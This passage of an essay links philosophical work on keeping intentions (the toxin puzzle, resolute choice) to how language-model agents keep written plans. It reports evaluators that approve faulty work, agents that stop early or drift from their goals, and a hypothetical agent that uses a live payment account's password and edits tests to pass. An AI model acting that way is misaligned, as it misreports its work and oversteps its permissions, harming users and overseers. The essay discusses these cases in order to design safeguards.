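| 5 | 50 / 1 = 50 | 100 / 4 = 25 | $50 |

On day 0 the assistant plans to wait, but after day 3 it prefers the smaller refund. This preference reversal occurs even though the offer never changed and the assistant could have worked out the whole table on day 0.

The reversal happens because the formula makes a reward's value climb steeply just before it arrives. If each day of delay multiplied the value by a fixed number d, the $100 would be worth 2d³ times as much as the $50 on every day up to day 5, so the ranking would never change. A designer can avoid the reversal by discounting at a constant rate, but an assistant that learns its user's preferences from her choices may learn her reversals too.

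### Three ways to respond

An agent can follow whatever it currently prefers, plan only what it expects to do (sophisticated choice), or carry out the best plan because it adopted that plan (resolute choice, which the philosopher Edward McClennen defends):

| Response | Plan on day 0 | Action on day 5 | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the current preference | Wait | Take the money | $50 |
| Sophisticated choice | Take the money on day 5 | Take the money | $50 |
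| Resolute choice | Wait | Wait | $100 |

The first agent makes a plan that it won't carry out, and anything it arranges that depends on getting the $100 will fail too. The sophisticated agent gets the same $50 but expects it. It would also pay the site $2 to block the early refund, because on day 0 it values waiting 2.8 more than taking the $50.

In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) traces sophisticated choice to two principles. An agent shouldn't form an intention if it expects that revising it will be rational when the time comes to act, and what it should do at that time depends on how it ranks its options then. Together, these principles rule out planning to wait for the $100. Resolute choice keeps the first principle and rejects the second. Holton objects that resolute choice leaves a person too little agency when she acts, as if she were a machine locked into its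 plan, but this objection has less force for an AI agent, which is a machine.

According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen wants an agent to carry out a plan only if the agent can defend it both when making the plan and when acting, on the grounds that planning saves resources the agent values at both times. For example, on day 5, an assistant that paid the $2 fee to block the early refund and one that is simply resolute are both waiting for $100, but the resolute one has $2 more. A critic can reply that, by its own ranking on day 5, the resolute assistant would do better still by taking the $50. McClennen and the critic disagree about whether that option should count.

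### The toxin puzzle

*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele, 1992) quotes a harder case that Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You would have the money by morning and would then be free to change your mind about drinking.

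Suppose a day's illness is as bad as losing $5,000. The possible results are:

| | You drink | You don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| You intended to drink | $995,000 | $1,000,000 |
| You didn't intend to drink | −$5,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, the money is either in your account or not, and in both cases you are $5,000 better off if you don't drink. But if you know at midnight that you will reason this way, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink, so you end up with nothing. Someone who would go through with it ends up with $995,000.

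In McClennen's version of the toxin puzzle, a machine also tests whether you would carry out your intention, so you can't win by talking yourself into the intention at midnight and backing out the next day. He thinks you should adopt the plan and drink the toxin, because a policy of sticking to such plans gets you the money.

David Gauthier's condition also supports drinking. As *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?* (Mintoff, 2002) reports it, you may rationally keep a commitment if you expect your life to go better than if you had never made one. Drinking meets this condition because it leaves you with $995,000 instead of nothing.

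The condition doesn't support every commitment. Suppose the assistant threatens to cancel a hotel booking unless the user gets free breakfast, and the hotel refuses. If cancelling would leave the user worse off than if the assistant had never made the threat, the assistant should keep the room. But a hotel that knows this has no reason to believe the threat.

Bratman agrees with Kavka that you shouldn't drink the toxin. When you deliberate in the afternoon, you should compare only what can still happen, which is a painless afternoon or a painful one. He accepts that a rational person will therefore miss out on the million dollars.

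The puzzle still works with an imperfect mind-reader. Wapner (2024) recalculates the offer for an imperfect lie detector and puts the accuracy of current ones at 70% to 80%. At 75%, someone who intends to drink and does so can expect 0.75 × $1,000,000 − $5,000 = $745,000, while someone who lies about intending to drink can expect $250,000. With these payoffs, committing has the higher expected payoff as long as the detector is right more than 50.25% of the time. A program's intentions may also be easier to test than a person's, because others can sometimes inspect its code or run a copy of it.

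### Whether an intention can create its own reason

If intending to do something gave you a reason to do it, it seems you could justify any foolish action by first intending it. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping. Suppose an assistant's reasons favor one hotel over another by 65 points to 60, but it picks the second by mistake. If its intention added 10 points to the second hotel, the total would be 70, and the assistant's reasons would then favor the hotel it had picked by mistake.

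Mintoff nevertheless thinks that intentions can make actions rational. He starts from an offer that Howard Sobel describes, in which someone will give you a nickel now if you intend to hand over a red pencil in five minutes, whether or not you later do. It seems that a rational person could accept. She has no reason to hand over the pencil before she accepts, but afterwards handing it over must be rational, because rational people don't intend to do irrational things.

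Mintoff considers four explanations. The first is that intentions are just desires and beliefs, which he rejects in other work. The second is that an intention makes the alternatives impossible for the person to choose. He replies that someone who can't do otherwise isn't acting on an intention, and that she can't correct a mistake. A firm decision that she can still revoke would usually be just as useful and less risky, though he admits that an irrevocable one would be more useful in the toxin puzzle.

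The third explanation is that an intention makes the action more attractive indirectly. For example, a person may value being steadfast. But suppose two roads to San Francisco are equally good, she picks one, and her steadfastness adds 10 points to its value. If she then learns that the other road is 5 points better, she will stay on the worse one, even if switching takes no effort. She may also make preparations that raise the value of following through, such as paying deposits on hotels in France. But preparations don't always have this effect. If you accept $30 to mow someone's lawn while he is away, driving over and unloading the mower won't make mowing any more appealing.

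That leaves the fourth explanation, Gauthier's view that some intentions are reasons in their own right. Mintoff concludes only that this view deserves a closer look, and leaves its defence for later. His argument also depends on its first step, that a rational person can accept the nickel. Someone who thinks no rational person can intend to drink the toxin could also deny that step.

Bratman responds to the bootstrapping problem by arguing that an intention plays a different role from an ordinary reason. An intention to take the coach only sets further problems to solve and rules out conflicting options, without adding to the case for the coach. Those two effects are justified because planning helps agents get what they want.

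Alonso (2024) argues in *A Hybrid View of Commitment* that much of an intention's stability comes from outside the intention. A woman doodling in a café for no reason will stop for almost anything, such as a chat with a pleasant neighbour. If she is doodling to avoid an annoying neighbour, she may put off an errand that she would otherwise have left to do at once, because having a reason to doodle makes her intention harder to dislodge. On this view, an assistant that stores the reason for each intention can judge how much opposition the intention should withstand.

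### Persistence and sunk costs

Money an agent has already spent and can't recover is a sunk cost. It isn't a reason to continue, but past spending can change which option is better from now on. Makowski describes one of Bratman's arguments for stability, the snowball effect, in which acting on an intention changes the world in ways that can make continuing more sensible.

Suppose finishing the New York plan would cost another $30 and give the user an evening worth $100, while switching to Washington would cost another $80 and give her an evening worth $120. New York is the better choice, with a net value of $70 compared with $40, whether the assistant has already spent $50 or $500 on it. If the Washington evening were worth $200, the assistant should switch, even if it had spent $500 on New York.

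The assistant has already spent $495 on the nonrefundable hotel room in New York, whichever city she visits. If she switches cities, she gives up a room she could still have used. If she could now book an equally good room for $300, the assistant should count that loss as $300 at most.

Being disposed to drink the toxin is what got you the money, whereas being disposed to honour sunk costs usually gets you nothing. The two differ in this way even though drinking may look like a similar mistake, since the money is yours by then. But this difference defends the disposition to drink, and Bratman objects to the act of drinking.

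### Habits that justify themselves by results

Habit usually determines whether people reconsider a plan, so Bratman (1992) proposes a two-tier view. He judges habits of reconsidering by how well they serve what the person wants over the long run, and each decision to reconsider or not by whether it came from a good enough habit. Suppose someone arrives at a theatre and finds that tickets cost more than she expected. If she has a good habit of ignoring such differences, it is reasonable for her to go in, even if comparing her options again would have led her to choose a piano concert.

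J. J. C. Smart raised a problem for moral theories that justify rules by their good results. Suppose keeping promises is such a rule, but breaking a promise made to a dying person on a desert island would do more good. Smart called keeping the promise anyway "superstitious rule-worship". Someone who accepts the rule only for its results seems to have no reason to ignore the results in this case.

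Bratman avoids the problem by restricting his view to cases where habit determines whether the agent reconsiders. His view therefore doesn't cover the clear cases mentioned earlier, in which a reflective person should normally reconsider whatever her habits. In the toxin case, it is obvious by the afternoon that drinking would be pointless, so a habit of not reconsidering no longer justifies keeping to the plan.

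Bratman could have claimed instead that every good habit includes an exception for obvious cases. He doesn't, because a habit without the exception may have better results in the toxin puzzle. This makes the restriction look a little awkward, since it doesn't itself depend on results. McClennen pressed the point by arguing that Bratman already values habits for helping people coordinate with their future selves, and that winning the million dollars requires this kind of coordination.

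Bratman took McClennen to be defending an unrestricted two-tier view, on which an agent follows a justified policy even when breaking it would obviously be better. McClennen, writing with Laura DeHelian, replied that this wasn't his position. They hold that their alternative also reduces Smart's problem, and that Bratman could adopt it without contradicting his main analysis of plans. If the later self also gains from being resolute, she has her own reason to stick to the plan and isn't merely obeying a rule. Some of the problem remains, because when the afternoon comes she would still gain more by pouring the toxin away.

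### The no-regret condition

Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998) proposed a further condition to distinguish temptation from the toxin case. According to Holton's notes, the condition is that you will be glad at the end if you stick to the plan, and will regret it if you don't.

Waiting for the refund meets the condition if the assistant's user will be glad on day 8 to have $100 and would be sorry to have settled for $50. Drinking the toxin doesn't meet it. The money was already yours, so by the end of the plan you would have been ill for nothing, and you wouldn't regret having left the vial alone. The condition therefore recommends waiting for the refund but not drinking the toxin, while pure resolute choice recommends both and sophisticated choice recommends neither.

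Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes someone with a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner because a second spoils her evening's work. Each night she briefly prefers two glasses to one, for that night only. He argues that there is a presumption in favor of following a plan, which a clear preference for something else normally overrides. But a planning agent cares how she will see the matter later, so if she knows she will regret the second glass, her current preference is no longer enough to override the plan.

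He also argues that her policy has a better claim to represent where she stands, because it organizes her thought and action over many evenings, while her preference for a second glass concerns only this one.

Holton's counterexample is Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and promises undying commitment to whichever he is with. It would be rational for him to choose one and stay with her. But if he is naturally contented, he won't regret either choice, and if he is naturally discontented, he won't be glad of either. The condition fails in either case, so it can't be necessary for rational persistence. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers another counterexample and argues that the real issue is whether the agent can trust herself.

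*How Temptation Works* (Schwenkler, 2024) points out that a tempted person often feels sure that giving in will make her happy, and is sometimes right. An artificial agent has a similar difficulty, because it needs to predict later regret without its current preferences distorting the prediction. A designer could have the agent make this prediction when it makes the plan and store the two together.

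### Resolutions

Holton's answer to temptation is the resolution, which Schwenkler explains is an intention to do something together with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. Holton thinks temptation often works by corrupting judgement. When Homer's alarm goes off for his Saturday run, he starts to think that he has had a draining week and could begin next weekend. If he reconsidered, he might sincerely conclude that he should stay in bed, so he does better to get up without reopening the question.

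Schwenkler replies that Homer can't have resolved to run no matter what. He should stay at home if he has hurt his ankle or been up all night with sick children, and he can't list every such exception in advance. He therefore has to leave some room for reconsidering, but then he can also treat a tempting excuse as an exception.

An agent can also fail to carry out a plan without ever reconsidering it. Schwenkler describes deciding one morning to finish part of a paper by noon. He gets coffee, answers emails, reads a chapter and reformats his bibliography, and at noon he has written almost nothing. He never gave up his decision. Each distraction seemed compatible with it, so he had no regret to anticipate and no temptation to reconsider that he could resist. An assistant told to "keep dinner cheap" could fail in the same way by approving one small extra after another. A limit of $60 would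 be harder to violate without noticing, but not every goal has a numerical limit.

Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticizes both Bratman and Holton, and suggests that a person who commits herself expects to be "swept along" later by the story she is part of. *Resolution and Resolve* objects to a premise of the whole debate, that an agent's preferences at each moment determine what is rational at that moment. It argues that philosophers have taken this premise from economics too uncritically. Without it, there is much less of a puzzle about why Homer should get up.

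### What a designer would have to accept

Bratman conjectures that a designer can install whichever policy works best overall, which amounts to applying the unrestricted view to artificial planners. The designer doesn't personally have to follow the policy when it works badly, so whether the policy should include an exception for obvious cases depends only on results.

Suppose an assistant must keep to its plan except when abandoning it seems obviously better, and it uses this exception twenty times. It is right 15 times and gains $10 each time, but five times its impatience has misled it and it loses $50 each time. It gains $150 and loses $250 in total, so it would do better without the exception. If it were right 19 times, it would gain $190 and lose $50, and the designer should keep the exception.

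If the designer leaves the exception out, the agent will sometimes carry out a plan when stopping would plainly be better. The policy should therefore cover only changes in preference that the agent could have foreseen. If the agent learns that the vial contains a deadly poison, it should reconsider, because that is new information.

Bratman's suggestion also assumes that the designer justifies the policy and the system only follows it. An agent that can examine its own policies is in the position Smart described, because it can see that its policy exists for the sake of results and that breaking it would have better results in this case. The designer would have to prevent the agent from acting on that argument, or give it a reason it can accept at the time for sticking to the plan. McClennen and DeHelian try to provide such a reason, and say that their approach needs no separate standards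 for people and machines.

Finally, the user's own preference may oppose the plan. Suppose she agrees on day 0 to wait for the $100, then asks for the $50 on day 5. The assistant can't reliably tell whether she is giving in to temptation or needs the money. Unless she asked it beforehand to hold her to the plan, it should remind her of the $100 and then do what she asks.

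## Keeping a written plan in force in language-model agents

An assistant can remind its user on day 5 of what she decided on day 0 only if it still has the plan. A conventional BDI program can keep its plan easily because it looks up its intentions in a data structure on every cycle. A language model retains nothing between calls. It chooses each action based on its context, the text that the surrounding software sends it. A plan can therefore affect the agent's actions only if it is in that text or if the software acts on it directly.

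Suppose the weekend assistant's booking program sometimes pays twice when the theatre's payment page times out, and a coding agent has to fix this. The agent's plan could be in any of four places, including the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text:

| Where the plan is | In a long run | When the software summarizes the conversation | After a restart | Who can change it |
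|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Stays, among more and more other text | Survives only if the summary includes it | Disappears unless the software reloads the conversation | The user or the model, by writing something new |
| A task list or file | Stays, but has no effect unless the agent rereads it | Survives | Survives | Anyone who can edit the file, usually including the agent |
| A program that hands out the steps | Stays, along with the agent's place in it | Survives | Survives if the program saves its state | The designer, and the model where the program allows it |
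| The model's activations | Stays while the text behind it remains in the context | Survives only if the model can rebuild it from the summary | Disappears | Researchers with access to the model's internals |

### Plan files and handoffs

Developers have mostly kept written plans in files. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a design in which an agent sets up a project, and each later session makes some progress and leaves a written update. A new session learns the state of the work from a progress file and the project's version history. According to a conference page summarizing the design (AI Engineer, 2026), the setup also includes a list of features, each marked as passing or failing its tests. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, partly because its models were less likely to overwrite it. This makes accidental changes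 rarer, but an agent that can edit the file can still mark its own work as finished.

In a 2026 post on building whole applications, Anthropic compares two ways to continue when the context fills up. Compaction replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. A context reset starts a new agent with an empty context and a handoff file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit, and compaction didn't fix this, so the developers used resets. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so they stopped using resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that assumptions about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve.

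Software can also delete selected parts of the context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes removing old tool results and blocks of the model's reasoning. If the coding agent wrote its plan only in its reasoning, removing those blocks could delete the plan.

The application-building system divided the work among a planner, a generator that wrote the code, and an evaluator that tested it. The planner specified what to build but left most technical details open, because an early mistake in them would affect everything built on top. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on the criteria for completing it, and one stage had 27. The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment because at first it would find a real fault in the work and then justify approving it anyway.

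Given the same one-sentence request for a game maker, this system produced a game that the developer could play, while a single agent produced one that didn't respond to input. The system cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. This is one comparison by the system's own developer, and the plan was only one of several differences. When he later simplified the system for Opus 4.6, he removed the stages but kept the planner, because the generator built fewer features without it.

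### Whether agents follow written plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a system that uses a language model to fix faults in software. Its instructions include a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the fault with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch. Nothing forces the model to follow it. The researchers tested four models with eight variations of the plan and scored each run's compliance:

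PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

PPC is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out, and POC is the share that it started in the right relative order. PPF is 1 if the agent did nothing outside the plan, and lower if it added other kinds of action. Suppose the coding agent finds the payment code, patches it and stops. It has carried out two of the four phases in the right order, so PPC and POC are both 0.5, PPF is 1 and PC is about 0.63. If it carries out all four phases but writes its test before it looks at the code, POC is 0.75 and PC is about 0.91.

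All four models fixed fewer faults without the plan, and repeating it every five steps improved success for all four. But some of their behavior didn't depend on the plan. Devstral-small, a model specialized for coding, followed much the same phases without one. When the researchers told it to patch the code before reproducing the fault, it often reproduced the fault first.

GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction step on easier problems. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones. This difference could easily be chance, but a likely reason is that the model followed the plan more closely on hard problems. Low compliance can therefore mean that an agent has sensibly adapted its plan, and Liu and colleagues advise against training agents simply to maximize compliance.

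A plan with a missing phase could be worse than no plan. When the instructions left out the reproduction phase, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced faults less consistently and fixed fewer faults than with no plan. DeepSeek-R1 also did much worse, but in 349 cases it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, so its result is weaker evidence about planning.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test. Three models wrote their own plans, and a program checked whether they carried out every step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. When the plan was only included in the prompt, agents followed it in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks and in 42% to 68% on a fourth, WebArena, a set of website tasks.

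Agents followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as followed only if every step matches. An agent with an 85% chance of following each step would follow a four-step plan 52% of the time and a seven-step plan 32% of the time. The actual decline was steeper, perhaps partly because harder tasks tend to have longer plans.

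These percentages are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent has followed a step. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the checking program's agreement with two people was 0.31 and 0.34, and the two people's agreement with each other was only 0.35. Liu and colleagues' checks of broad phases scored 0.99. People agree more readily on whether an agent has written a test than on whether an action amounted to step 4 of its plan. A designer who wants to monitor a plan should therefore write steps with results that a program can check.

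### Giving control to a program

Oota and colleagues also had separate programs carry out the plans. One kept to a fixed plan, another revised the plan after each step, and a third tried several plans and picked the best result. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Model | No plan | Plan in the prompt | Program with a fixed plan | Program that revises the plan | Program that tries several plans |
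|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 53.5% | 54.0% | 55.0% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.2% | 15.3% | 51.5% | 55.0% | 49.5% |

DeepSeek's headline rise from 48% to 92% came from trying several plans, which gives an agent several chances to succeed, so the fixed-plan program is a better test of whether enforcement helps. That program made a large difference for Gemma, a modest one for DeepSeek and almost none for Qwen. Revising the plan after each step helped all three further. A fourth program, which split each task into subgoals and gave them to separate workers, did better still, with success rates of 84.0% for DeepSeek, 71.4% for Qwen and 60.0% for Gemma.

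A program can also enforce a bad plan. Another language model rated the plans, but its ratings correlated only weakly with success (no stronger than 0.18). The models also weren't good at choosing which kind of program to use. DeepSeek succeeded on 72% of ALFWorld tasks when it chose for each task, compared with 92% when it always tried several plans.

### Drifting from the goal

An agent can follow each step of a plan and still lose track of the plan's purpose. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested agents for goal drift, a tendency to move away from the assigned goal over time. They gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives, or had them first pursue a different goal as a means to the assigned one. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens. Every agent drifted to some extent, some much more than others.

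*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that most of the newer models it tested resisted direct pressure. In one simulation, recent models usually kept to their assigned goal of maximizing a hedge fund's profits. But when they took over a conversation in which a weaker agent had already drifted from that goal, they often continued in the same direction. How well a model prioritized instructions by source poorly predicted whether it would resist.

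Drift can continue after a handoff, because a new agent may treat its predecessor's conduct as evidence of what the user wants. Suppose one coding session gives up on finding a payment fault and starts tidying the code. If the next session receives the whole conversation, it may carry on tidying. A short handoff note is safer, as Chowdhury's experiments with summaries suggest, but the software should copy the goal into it from the user's original request rather than let the agent that drifted rewrite it.

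An agent that repeatedly summarizes its context can lose a goal or restriction even when nothing pushes it to drop one. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping "don't use the live payment account", the restriction has a 67% chance of surviving twenty summaries (0.98²⁰). Keeping the restriction in a separate file avoids this risk.

### Plans that don't appear in the text

A model can also plan without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", activation patterns corresponding to possible rhymes such as "rabbit" appeared before the model wrote any of the second line.

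The researchers then changed these activations. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit", and when they added "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green". The model had therefore chosen a target word in advance and used it to shape the words before it. By the test in the first section, this is at least similar to a plan, because the stored word affects what the model writes next.

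Researchers have found longer internal plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network that Plays Sokoban*, and Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks that had learned the game from rewards, without a built-in planning program. Simple classifiers could predict the networks' later moves from their internal states. When the researchers used the classifiers to alter those states, the networks' moves changed to match. The networks also solved more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving.

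These experiments show planning over one line of verse or one puzzle, not over a day of coding. The Sokoban network passes its internal state from one move to the next, whereas a language model that restarts has to rebuild its activations from text. But the results mean that a written plan may not be the only plan affecting an agent's behavior. If the file lists "run the tests" but the model is already on course to finish early, reading the file won't reveal this, though software can still check whether the tests ran.

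### What a stored intention still lacks

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) reviews how far recent agents have adopted mechanisms from ten older families of architecture, including BDI. It distinguishes systems that only store something, such as an intention, from systems in which a defined event makes the stored item change what the agent does. By this standard, a saved checkpoint isn't a commitment, because it lets an agent resume a task without determining whether the agent should. Handing a task to another agent isn't a commitment either, unless the software records why the task is still active and what would end it.

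They propose a lasting record of the goal, the reason for it, the plan, the conditions for continuing or reconsidering, and the agent's authority. A governor, a program outside the model, decides whether to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon the task, or change the method:

a = G(x, p)

Here p is what the model proposes, x is the stored state, G is the governor's rule and a is the action the governor authorizes. If the coding agent proposes to stop because it has "made good progress", the governor can look up the completion tests and refuse. The model also needs the governor's approval to adopt a new goal.

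Several newer systems have parts of this. Fan and Lan describe hybrids of BDI and language models that keep explicit beliefs, intentions and plans and use them to control the agent. Cognitive Control Architecture compares an agent's actions with a graph of what it is supposed to do, and sends deviations to a separate component for a decision. Devil's Advocate can reflect on a failed plan and backtrack, but it keeps no lasting record of an intention that the model must follow. Fan and Lan found no system that combined the full set of rules in a form that other agents could reuse.

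This finding is provisional because one person did the coding and the search ended on 26 July 2026. The researchers had also identified a similar gap in how agents manage skills, then found that a system called GraSP already filled it. The programs that Oota and colleagues tested in September don't fill the gap for intentions. They control the steps, and one of the programs can revise them, but they don't decide whether the goal is still worth pursuing.

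Some of the missing rules aren't new. By 2008, Thangarajah and colleagues had worked out how BDI agents could suspend, resume and abort tasks. But nobody has shown that adding these rules to a language-model agent would improve its results. Fan and Lan list ways such an agent could fail, including by holding on to an outdated commitment or switching back and forth between methods.

### Keeping the goal but exceeding the permission

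A more persistent agent may also pursue its goal by means that its user never allowed. OpenAI discussed this risk in a July 2026 post on models that work over long periods. The persistence that helps a model finish a difficult task can also lead it to look for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask.

Suppose the payment company's test service rejects the coding agent's password, and the agent finds the password for the live account in a settings file. If it used the live account to finish the fix, every completion test would pass, but the agent would have charged someone's card. It would not have drifted from its goal, and a stronger commitment to that goal would make the problem worse. The bank robbery in van Zee and colleagues' logic has the same form, since the plan is coherent but depends on an unacceptable step.

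The stored plan should state both the goal and any limits on how the agent may pursue it. If the limits are only in the opening conversation, a summary may omit them, and an agent that starts a new session by reading only the plan file won't see them. Recording the limits also lets the agent avoid planning steps it isn't allowed to take, and know to ask for help when an action is refused.

An agent can ignore a written limit, so the software should enforce as many limits as it can. Nowaczyk recommends giving each tool only narrow permissions, such as reading data or running a simulation, and capping any action that has real effects. In the payment case, the agent shouldn't have had access to the live password. But tool permissions can't cover everything. An agent that may edit code can usually also edit a test to make it pass, so the plan has to rule that out explicitly.

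The same limits should apply when an agent delegates. Ferreira distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from whoever assigns it a particular subtask. The coding agent can assign a helper to write a test, but it can't give the helper permission to use the live account, because it doesn't have that permission itself.

### A plan record for a coding task

A full record for the payment fault might look like this halfway through the work:

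| Field | Entry | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Each booking request leads to at most one payment | The user |
| Reason | Customers have paid twice after time-outs | The user |
| Permitted means | Edit the payment code, add tests, use the test account | The user |
| Ask first | Add a library, change the database | The user |
| Forbidden means | Use the live account, weaken or delete existing tests | The user |
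| Steps | 1. Find the code that retries payments (done)<br>2. Write a test that reproduces the double payment (done)<br>3. Check whether the first payment succeeded before retrying (in progress)<br>4. Run all tests (not started) | The agent, within the permitted means |
| Completion tests | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code; all existing tests pass | The user; the test program records the results |
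| Suspend if | The test service is unavailable; on resuming, repeat step 2's test | The user |
| Reconsider the method if | Three patches fail, or the fault turns out to be elsewhere | The user |
| Abandon if | The payment company provides no way to prevent or detect a repeated payment, or the user replaces the company | The user |
| Effort limit | Four hours and $20, then ask | The user |
| Change log | 14:10: the agent changed step 3 from "wait longer before retrying", because the test still produced two payments | The software adds entries; nobody deletes them |

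The agent can decide the details of the patch and revise its steps without asking, but the record doesn't allow it to change the goal or the tests to make the task easier. The software should send the goal, the limits and the current step to the model at regular intervals, and include the whole record in any handoff.

If the test service rejects the agent's password, the agent can't continue with the permitted means, so the governor suspends the task and asks the user for a new password. When she supplies it, the agent repeats the test from step 2 before it returns to the patch, in case someone has changed the payment code in the meantime.
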